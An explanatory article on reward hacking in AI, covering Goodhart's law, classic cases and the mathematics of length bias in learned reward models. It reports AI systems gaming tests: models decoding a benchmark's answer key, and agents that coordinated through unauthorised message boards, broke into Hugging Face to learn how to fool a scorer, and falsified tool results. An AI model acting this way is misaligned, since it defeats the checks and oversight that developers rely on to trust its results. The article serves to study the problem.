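# Reward hacking: how to tell a higher score from a real improvement

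## What reward hacking is, and how it resembles cramming for an exam

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises the score its developers use to train or judge it, without achieving what they meant the score to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of practical safety problems in machine learning, gives a hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can collect the reward by closing its eyes. Researchers have since found real cases in video games, simulated robots, chatbots and programs that write software. Developers rely on scores to learn whether a system has improved, but a higher score alone doesn't show whether the system is better or has only become better at getting the score.

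### Training on a score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as making a move in a game, answering a question, or changing a piece of software. A scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing what to do next. The developers' goals affect the policy only through the reward, so anything they wanted but did not score has no effect.

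The number is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, which is what the developers want whether or not anyone can measure it. Rogero (2026) gives examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code. Developers settle for proxies because asking people is slow and expensive, people's answers are noisy, and nobody has a formula for truthfulness.

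*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes where each common kind of reward for large language models falls short. Human feedback reduces many values, which vary with context, to a single number. Feedback from another AI carries over that AI's blind spots. Automatic checks on the final answer, such as comparing it with the correct answer to a mathematics problem, ignore how the model got there, so a lucky guess with an invented argument gets the same reward as a valid proof.

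People cannot score every attempt in a long training run, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate their judgement. People, or another AI, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. This spares developers from having to define a good answer in advance, and Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. But the policy is now trained to score well on a prediction of someone's opinion, and both the opinion and the prediction can be wrong.

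### The definition and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the intended goal, or that harms it. The strategy or feature that raises the proxy is the shortcut, so the robot's shortcut is closing its eyes. Krakovna and colleagues call the same thing specification gaming. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, reward over-optimisation, reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation as synonyms or near relatives, although goal misgeneralisation is a different failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines reward hacking briefly as gaining high reward by exploiting a reward that its designers specified wrongly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a stricter, mathematical definition, which requires performance on the true goal to fall. The everyday definition also covers a score that rises while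 performance on the goal stays the same.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the specification, not the learning algorithm. For someone who designs algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole is even a good sign, because it has found a new way to do exactly what the reward specifies. Better algorithms can therefore make the problem worse. When a reward is slightly wrong, a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit, where a weaker one would have missed it and ended up closer to what the designer wanted.

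An unexpected strategy isn't always a hack. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surprised human experts with its Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, but the move helped it win, which is what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell this kind of novelty from the undesirable kind. The distinction depends on what the designers intended, which they have rarely written down in full.

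In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* applies it to the cleaning robot. Normally the robot uses more bleach when it does more cleaning, so bleach use looks like a fair measure of work. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. The correlation between bleach use and cleaning was real, but it held only while nothing was trying to use up bleach.

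*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counts Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking. The other five are these:

- The agent sees only part of what matters. A robot with a partial view of the office can earn reward only for the mess it sees, which is why closing its eyes pays.
- The goal is abstract, so the designers need a learned model to score it, and such a model can give absurdly high values to odd inputs.
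- The objective feeds on itself. If an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, they attract more clicks because of the type, and clicks stop showing which adverts are useful.
- The system is complicated. More complex agents have more strategies available, and the chance that one of them exploits a flaw in the reward goes up accordingly.
- The reward exists somewhere physical, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with it. Researchers call this wireheading.

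If the causes on the list are this general, careful designers will run into them too, so reward hacking isn't always one designer's blunder that a better objective would fix. The decade since has mostly supported this. Rogero's September 2026 review finds that making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but that the field still has no remedy that keeps working as models become more capable.

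### Failures that are not reward hacking

Plain incompetence is the easiest to distinguish from reward hacking, because the model cannot do the task and its score is low. A software fault counts as a reward hack only if it raises the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. If the same error only crashed the program or set the reward to zero, it would be an ordinary bug, and training would not favour the behaviour that triggers it.

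Goal misgeneralisation is harder to tell apart from reward hacking, because the model learns to pursue something else even though the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still ran competently to the end.

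*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure in a simulated three-dimensional world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following, even as its penalties mounted. For contrast, they also turned the original agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. That second failure is incompetence, because the agent lost its skills. The agent that followed the wrong partner could still navigate, but it used that skill for the wrong end.

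A developer can usually tell which failure has occurred by looking at the score. A system that hacks its reward gets a misleadingly high score, whereas the CoinRun agent correctly gets a low score when it runs past the coin. A developer who watches only the reward would therefore notice the CoinRun failure as soon as the coin moved, but could miss reward hacking indefinitely.

The boundary between the two failures is still somewhat unclear. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, and by that standard, always putting the coin in the same place was a specification error. It was also easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Both failures also arise because some unintended rule gets as much reward in training as the intended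 one.

### The exam, with numbers

Most people first meet Goodhart's law at school. Suppose a syllabus has 200 topics, and the exam is supposed to represent all of them. A student guesses from past papers that 90% of the marks will come from just 40 topics, learns those thoroughly and ignores the rest. The guess is right, and the student gets all of the marks for those topics and no others, scoring 90%.

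If the same student took a fresh exam with questions spread evenly over the syllabus, the expected score would be 20%, because the student knows 40 of the 200 topics. With 50 questions, luck would typically move the result by five or six points. A classmate who had studied everything and could answer 70% of the questions on any topic would score 70% on both exams. The crammer would therefore finish 20 points ahead of the classmate on the original exam and 50 points behind on the fresh one.

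If the student began the term knowing nothing, the exam mark rose by 90 points while knowledge of the syllabus rose by 20. The student gained the other 70 points because the exam happened to cover what they had revised.

Education researchers call this score inflation. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, gives the example of a magazine that picks its interns with a 40-word vocabulary test. Forty well-chosen words are a reasonable sample of a typical applicant's huge vocabulary. But if someone teaches the applicants all 40 words just before the test, most of them will score well, and the test will no longer show who has the larger vocabulary, even though, as Koretz stresses, the test itself has no flaw.

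*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the comparison with machine learning explicit. In its example, Alice loves history and has spent weeks immersed in Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob has learned the book by rote. Bob does better on an exam that asks how many elephants Hannibal had, so grades alone would make him look like the better historian.

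The parts of the exam correspond to the parts of AI training as follows.

| In the exam | In AI training |
|---|---|
| The student | The policy |
| Knowledge of all 200 topics | The intended goal |
| The exam and its marking | The proxy, such as a set of tests or a reward model |
| The mark | The reward |
| Revision guided by past papers | Reinforcement learning |
| Learning only the 40 favoured topics | The shortcut |
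| A fresh exam covering the syllabus evenly | A held-out test, whose items were unavailable during development, or a gold reward, a more trusted measure that developers keep out of training |

The fresh exam has to cover the syllabus evenly. If next year's exam has new questions but the same bias towards the 40 topics, the crammer scores 90% again. The same mistake is easy to make in machine learning, because the standard practice is to split one collection of data at random into training and test parts, and any bias in the collection appears in both. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the picture, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there, so testing it on more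 scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, gave something close to a fresh exam to real pupils. Their subject was a large, high-poverty American school district, unnamed by agreement, where a commercial multiple-choice test carried high stakes. The researchers gave third-grade pupils other tests of the same material:

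- On a parallel form of the district's own test, with the same design but different questions, the typical pupil came within two percentile points of the official result.
- On a test that matched the content but varied the format, with some open-ended questions, a separate group scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics than on the official test. That is about seven months of schooling. In reading the gap was 7 points.

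Lack of effort on a test without consequences probably doesn't explain most of the children's lower scores on the new test, because the parallel form had no consequences either and scores on it held up. The researchers also allowed for the harder question types by calibrating the new test in two other districts. The results were preliminary, came from one grade in one district, and were not uniform. When the team brought back the commercial test that the district had used until 1986, the median school did about as well on it in reading as on the current one. The mathematics results, though, fit the arithmetic of the 200 topics, because scores held up on new questions of the old type but were much lower on a different test of the same subject.

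### Copying, answer keys and altered grades

A crammer's knowledge is narrow but real. The applicants who learned the 40 words do know them. Koretz distinguishes this from coaching in exam tricks, such as eliminating the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Pupils who rely on elimination know less than their marks suggest, even about the tested material. Many shortcuts in AI are more like coaching than cramming. For example, if a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a chatbot can raise its score by padding its answers without learning even a small part of how to be helpful.

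Copying is different again. In DeepMind's 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies another student's answers without learning the material. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems that came with a hint in the prompt. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when they removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. The wrong hint is the stricter test, because a student who has done the work may still do worse without a neighbour's help, but only one who copies would repeat the neighbour's mistakes.

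Current models sometimes go looking for the answer key, rather than just copying an answer that happens to be within reach. Rogero describes a finding that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2026 about its model Claude Opus 4.6. During BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and searched for the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts to recover answer keys and sixteen failures.

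Finally, a student might change the grade in the school's records instead of gaming the exam. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this reward tampering, meaning improper influence on the process that produces the reward. The term excludes gaming a reward function that stays intact. Tampering still counts as reward hacking under the broad definition, because it raises the score without advancing the goal.

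These distinctions matter because a new exam does not catch every student. It exposes the one who crammed. It also exposes the one who copied, if there is nobody to copy from, and the one who had the answer key, if the new key is out of reach. It does not expose a student who can edit the school's records unless someone keeps the marks where that student cannot change them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

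A student who crams knows that the teacher wanted more, but that information may not be available to a model. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners, and the network learned to go by position. People would go by shape, but nothing in the data favoured shape over position. It makes little sense to call this cheating, because the network had no instruction to disobey.

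That excuse is now weak for large language models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When the evaluators asked about such strategies, the same models' answers disavowed them and correctly described them as unwanted by users, so ignorance of what users wanted does not explain the hacking. Instructions did little to prevent it. In figures from METR that Rogero reprints, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt included "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer likely intended.

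The analogy also understates how bad reward hacking can be, because cramming teaches the student something, which is why they still get 20% on the fresh exam. The robot with its eyes closed has cleaned nothing, and the one pouring away bleach uses up the supply without making the office any cleaner. A system can finish training with a higher score and do worse at the real task than when it started.

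The largest difference is that training changes the model. A student who crams for one exam can decide to study properly for the next, but in reinforcement learning each successful hack makes future hacking more likely, because the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. The effect can also spread beyond the original task, which no one would expect from cramming. Rogero cites research by Anthropic in which a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research.

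Despite these differences, AI systems need a fresh exam just as students do. Koretz's "acid test" of exam preparation is whether the gains carry over to other measures of the subject and to performance outside school. The equivalent for any AI system whose score has gone up is whether the improvement still appears on a test that its training could not fit and whose marks it cannot change.

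## Known examples and what went wrong in each

In the best-known cases of reward hacking, researchers usually noticed the problem because a score looked too good or because someone watched what the system was doing. They rarely had a new test ready. The cases go back to the early 1980s. In some, the score measured the wrong thing, the judge saw only part of the result, or the system interfered with the test itself. Recent language models have also searched for answers they were supposed to work out. Retellings have altered several of these stories, sometimes including the account of what went wrong.

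### Scores that counted the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent trained on those points and settled in an isolated lagoon, where it kept turning in a large circle and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

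OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. Someone who read only the benchmark results would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do. OpenAI did not report a fix but suggested three possible ones. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could rate some of the agent's runs. The agent could also train on many racing games and infer that finishing usually matters, though OpenAI warned that this inference could be wrong.

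Krakovna and colleagues present the boat as a case of badly designed reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it can learn before it first succeeds. In OpenAI's own account, though, the points were the game's score, so the mistake was to adopt an existing measure without checking what it counted.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, so the agent could collect its reward with little risk of falling.

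An example with invented numbers shows why circling earned a high score. Suppose the agent gets one point for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing when it moves away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it moves about 60 metres closer in one half of each lap and 60 metres away in the other. Each lap earns about 60 points and leaves the bicycle where it started. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points in total, but the agent can pass that total in seventeen laps and keep circling for more.

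If moving away cost as much as moving closer earned, each lap would add up to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which for the bicycle could rise as the goal gets nearer. The bonus for a step from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

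where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards that come one step later. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses around any closed loop cancel out. More generally, a policy that is best with the bonuses is also best without them. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lacked this form. Their rule protects only against bad hints, however. If the underlying reward is wrong, as it was in CoastRunners, shaping of this kind faithfully preserves the wrong goal.

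Karl Sims ran into a similar problem in 1994 with simulated evolution, which scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. His candidates were virtual creatures made of blocks, with simple neural networks to move their joints. Sims wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a burst of speed. Some added a somersault. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse into a stable position before scoring began.

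The fault in Sims's walking experiment was using speed as the measure of walking. The creatures had no target to reach, although many retellings say they reached one by falling onto it. Those retellings seem to mix in another of Sims's experiments from the same year, in which pairs of creatures competed for a cube. In that experiment, Sims made taller creatures start further back, partly to stop them from winning by toppling onto the cube.

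Peter Krcah later built on this work and found that fixing one loophole can open another. Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and at first scored them on the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into motionless towers. Krcah then scored them on how high they raised the block that had started closest to the ground, and some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. Krcah watched them and saw that they had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air without jumping.

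In 2017, researchers trained a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description of the task would also require the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one. Such conditions are easy to leave out because people assume them when they talk about stacking.

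### Judges that saw only part of the result

Developers can have people judge the result instead of writing down the conditions for a reward. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried this in 2017 with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They trained a reward model on the judgements of people who watched videos of the hand. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was grasping the ball. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

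Training made the robot more likely to put its hand in positions that had earned approval. This required no concept of a judge or a camera, although accounts of this case often describe the robot as fooling its judges. Krakovna and colleagues note that additional feedback can correct an agent that exploits errors in a reward model. More feedback would have been little help here if it had come from people looking at the same misleading picture, because the judges needed to see more of the scene.

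Automatic tests can miss failures too. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software through simulated evolution, favours versions that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

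Lehman and colleagues attribute such results to people writing tests with human programmers in mind. A human would be unlikely to submit an empty list as a repair, so the test's author had little reason to guard against it. Also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have exposed the shortcut.

Sometimes a score leaves out something an expert knows. Marc Schoenauer used simulated evolution to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored the layouts by a standard criterion in geology, and the best ones did very well. An expert rejected them immediately because they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. The expert's opinion served as a gold reward because the search had not used it.

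### Interference with the test or the scorekeeping

One of the earliest known cases comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, and used them to search for new ideas. It rated each heuristic by its share in valuable discoveries. When one of them, H59, rose to the top rating, Lenat looked into why. He found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable find, without discovering anything itself.

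Eurisko's heuristics could change the program's code, including any safeguard written into it, so Lenat moved part of the program into a protected section that the heuristics could not modify. Sims's creatures and the Lego arm needed a different repair, which was a better description of the task. Eurisko's rating could have been a sensible measure and still have failed, because the heuristics could write to the records it was based on.

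GenProg had the same weakness. In one set of experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors when the files were missing. A researcher who examined only one of those competitors would have found no trace of tampering. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

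Charles Ofria's small self-copying programs evolved to "play dead" when tested. He wanted to study how populations of these programs adapt to high mutation rates without letting them copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a time, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. This let them pass the test and still copy themselves quickly in the main environment.

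Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This slowed the rise but didn't stop it, because the organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and because it was tested only once, it could keep copying itself faster if it survived. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

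This is reward hacking only in a loose sense, because these organisms had no score to raise and the test could only remove them. It is still an early example of behaviour that differs between a test and normal operation. Making the test look more realistic was not enough to fix the problem, which Ofria solved only by monitoring the organisms outside the test.

### Language models that looked for the answer

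BrowseComp measures skill at web research by the number of correct answers, but Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes looked for the answer key instead of researching the questions. The key was online, encoded so that an ordinary search would not reveal the answers by accident. According to Rogero, the model decoded the answers after finding them. Anthropic documented the attempts when it analysed the runs.

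BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the model's two successful attempts could directly add at most about 0.16 percentage points to its score. It is debatable whether the model broke any rule, since its task was to find answers on the web and the key was there. But an answer taken from the key is not evidence of research skill, and encoding the answers protects a benchmark only until a model decodes them. Blocking the key may not be enough. Rogero describes a pattern across several models in which agents that cannot find leaked answers turn to a test's published source code, and then to copies on other sites.

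A far more serious case became public in July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. At first nobody outside OpenAI knew which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its own models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work to measure the most they could do.

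OpenAI initially said the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions, which they had inferred might be there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) later reported a more complicated motive. It summarises what three people from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research learned in a total of six days at OpenAI. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each running in a separate environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

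The message board began with one agent that had concluded its task had no legitimate solution. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the benchmark. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail anyone who had clearly cheated, so they spent days trying to make their cheats look legitimate. They most often said they joined the attack on Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to accounts and computers.

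The agents also tried to alter the records of their own activity. Greenblatt reports that over 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified tool results, although the ones investigators saw were conspicuous trial runs. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and aimed most of their effort at the scorer.

Security staff discovered the intrusion, not the people reading the benchmark results. Hugging Face's team detected and stopped the activity on its systems, and OpenAI's team noticed unusual activity on its own side. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and Rogero writes that the company found out only when this caused a system crash in early July. OpenAI closed the weaknesses the agents had used and continued training, but within days they had found another way to communicate through the same system.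 Rogero argues that training during those months reinforced the cheating because it was succeeding.

After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the prototype and barred researchers from using it. It also tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed research, and worked with Hugging Face to investigate. In a later technical report, OpenAI set out a plan that includes monitoring models' written reasoning, changes to training and stronger incident response. OpenAI also says in the report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. It had deliberately turned off its deployment safeguards for this test, and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not assess whether they would have worked.

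### From blind search to reasoning about the test

The early systems found their shortcuts by trial and error, without planning to cheat. Even Ofria's organisms, which look cunning, needed only a mutation that stopped them from copying themselves when certain inputs appeared.

A blind search responds only to the scores it gets, so a paper about the scorer cannot mislead it. The ExploitGym agents also acted on what they believed about the test. They had read about the benchmark, wrongly concluded that the scorer applied a certain penalty, and spent days guarding against it.

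Recent models often include an explicit rationale for reward hacking in their written reasoning. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included one. Models also still pick up unintended habits the older way, when training accidentally rewards those habits. In 2026 OpenAI found that some of its models kept mentioning goblins because a reward model had happened to favour such remarks.

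Hacks are harder to prevent when a model can reason about its test. A blind search finds a shortcut only by chance, and usually needs many attempts before it uses the shortcut consistently. A model that reasons about its test can look for a shortcut in a task it has never seen, and look for another if the first is blocked. It can also leave better evidence, because investigators can read its reasoning, whereas the GenProg program that deleted the files had no reasoning to read.

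In several of the older cases, the score itself was the first sign of a problem. H59's rating was suspiciously high, and GenProg's scores became perfect all at once. In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress but got nearly perfect results almost immediately. The software was applying forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero. The simulator therefore counted the landings as perfectly gentle, although a real aircraft would have been subjected to the full force.

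Only the CoastRunners boat's route showed that it was not racing. It scored 20% higher than human players, which would not have looked suspicious because a developer might hope for a gain of that size from a good racing agent.

### How common the problem is

Collections of anecdotes show that reward hacking occurs in many kinds of system, but not how often it occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in simulated evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020. Neither collection counts the experiments in which nothing went wrong, and both were more likely to attract surprising stories than dull ones.

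Published examples also undercount reward hacking, because researchers often fix a loophole without writing about it and can't report a hack they didn't notice. Lehman and colleagues think that a mismatch between the score and the researcher's intention is probably the most common way simulated evolution surprises its users. This is an informed impression from people in the field and isn't based on a count.

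The Hugging Face incident does not show how often models cheat in general either. The 700 agents that joined the attack shared messages and methods, so their actions were closer to one large event than to 700 separate decisions. To estimate how often models cheat, researchers have to give them a fixed set of tasks and count the attempts with and without cheating, as more recent tests of coding agents do.

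## How a learned reward model comes to reward a surface feature

In most of the cases above, someone chose the faulty score, such as points for hitting targets, the height of a block, or a test for numbers in order. A reward model's scores instead come from fitting the model to predict which answer a person chose. Fitting gives weight to anything that helps with that prediction, so longer or more flattering answers often score higher even though nobody decided they should.

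### From comparisons to a score

From raters' choices between pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model r that gives every answer a number, so that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper from 1952. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score would change nothing.

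The fitting minimises the average of −ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. A comparison adds 0.69 to the total when the two scores are equal, almost nothing when the winner's score is much higher, and more and more as the loser's score rises above the winner's. Developers usually start from a language model already tuned to answer questions and add a layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. That representation also carries information about length and tone, which the new layer can use.

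The word "quality" appears nowhere in the formula. The raters may have had quality in mind, but the fit only has their choices.

### A bonus of 0.85 for length

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs, each with one short and one long answer, and the long answer wins 70 times. Take a reward model whose only input is whether an answer is long. It gives short answers 0 and long answers some weight w. The total to minimise is

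−70 ln sigmoid(w) − 30 ln sigmoid(−w),

which is smallest when sigmoid(w) = 0.7. That makes w = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

This reward model predicts 70% of the raters' choices correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and it would do about as well on new comparisons from the same source. But padding a short answer until it counts as long, without adding any information, raises the answer's score by 0.85.

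The 0.85 is correct as a forecast, because long answers in this collection are more likely to win. The error is using the forecast as a reward, which makes length a target, as bleach was for the cleaning robot.

A reward model with some real ability to recognise quality can still keep the length bonus. Suppose the raters care only about quality and always pick the better answer, which is the longer one in 70 pairs of 100. Give the reward model a second input, a fact-checker that points to the better answer 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to length. The best fit gives a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, to the fact-checker's verdict and still gives 0.85 to length. Unless the fact-checker is perfect, length remains separate evidence about which answer won, so using it makes the predicted probabilities more accurate.

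In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons with the same formula but without a separate reward model. They find two ways a feature that raters don't care about can gain weight. Winners may have more of it than losers on average, so that it predicts the winner directly. Or differences in the feature may correlate with differences in real quality, so that it predicts the winner partly because quality does.

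Both routes depend on where the comparisons came from, so collecting more comparisons from the same source does not prevent either one. Increasing the number of pairs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the 0.85 estimate from about 0.22 to about 0.02, but this only gives the developers a more precise estimate of the same unwanted bonus.

### Why an obvious feature comes first

Fitting also tends to pick up an obvious feature before a subtle one. It starts with weights that predict nothing and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly, according to how much the adjustment improves the predictions. In the example, length differs in every pair, and 70 pairs push its weight up while 30 push it down, a net push of 40. Suppose only 5 pairs in 100 contain a factual slip, and the answer without the slip wins 95% of the time. The net push on the weight for factual slips is then 4.5, so the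 weight on length starts growing about nine times as fast, even though factual slips are the more reliable sign wherever they occur.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a pattern like this in real reward models. Over several passes through the training data, they tracked how far each model scored the winner above the loser in every comparison. For most comparisons the gap stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from them. When a model strongly preferred one answer, it was usually the longer one. The longer answer had usually won the comparisons that the model got confidently right, and the shorter answer had won the great majority of those it got confidently wrong. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased examples has an outsized effect on what the models learn.

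Surface features also have an advantage in the next stage, when the policy is trained. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so training shifts it towards them.

### What a policy does with the bonus

Training a policy on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known exact solution for an idealised version of this training:

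new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where β says how hard the training pushes towards reward.

Suppose the starting model writes a long answer half the time, and the reward is the length bonus alone. With β = 1, the trained policy writes a long answer 70% of the time, which matches how often the raters chose one. With β = 2 the share is 84%, and with β = 5 it is 98.6%. At β = 5, the policy almost always writes a long answer, even to the questions behind the 30% of comparisons where the raters chose the short one.

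In this example, an answer is either long or not, so the policy can get the bonus only once. Real reward models produce scores on a continuous scale, and if those scores keep rising with length, a policy can keep increasing its score by writing longer answers.

### Length bias in practice

Length in the example is a spurious feature, meaning a property that goes along with quality in the training data but is not part of it. Reward models have at least two other sources of error:

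- Raters may really prefer something that the designers do not want, such as flattery or a confident tone. A reward model that predicts those raters perfectly will still reward it.
- An answer may be unlike anything the raters compared, in which case their choices put no limit on its score.

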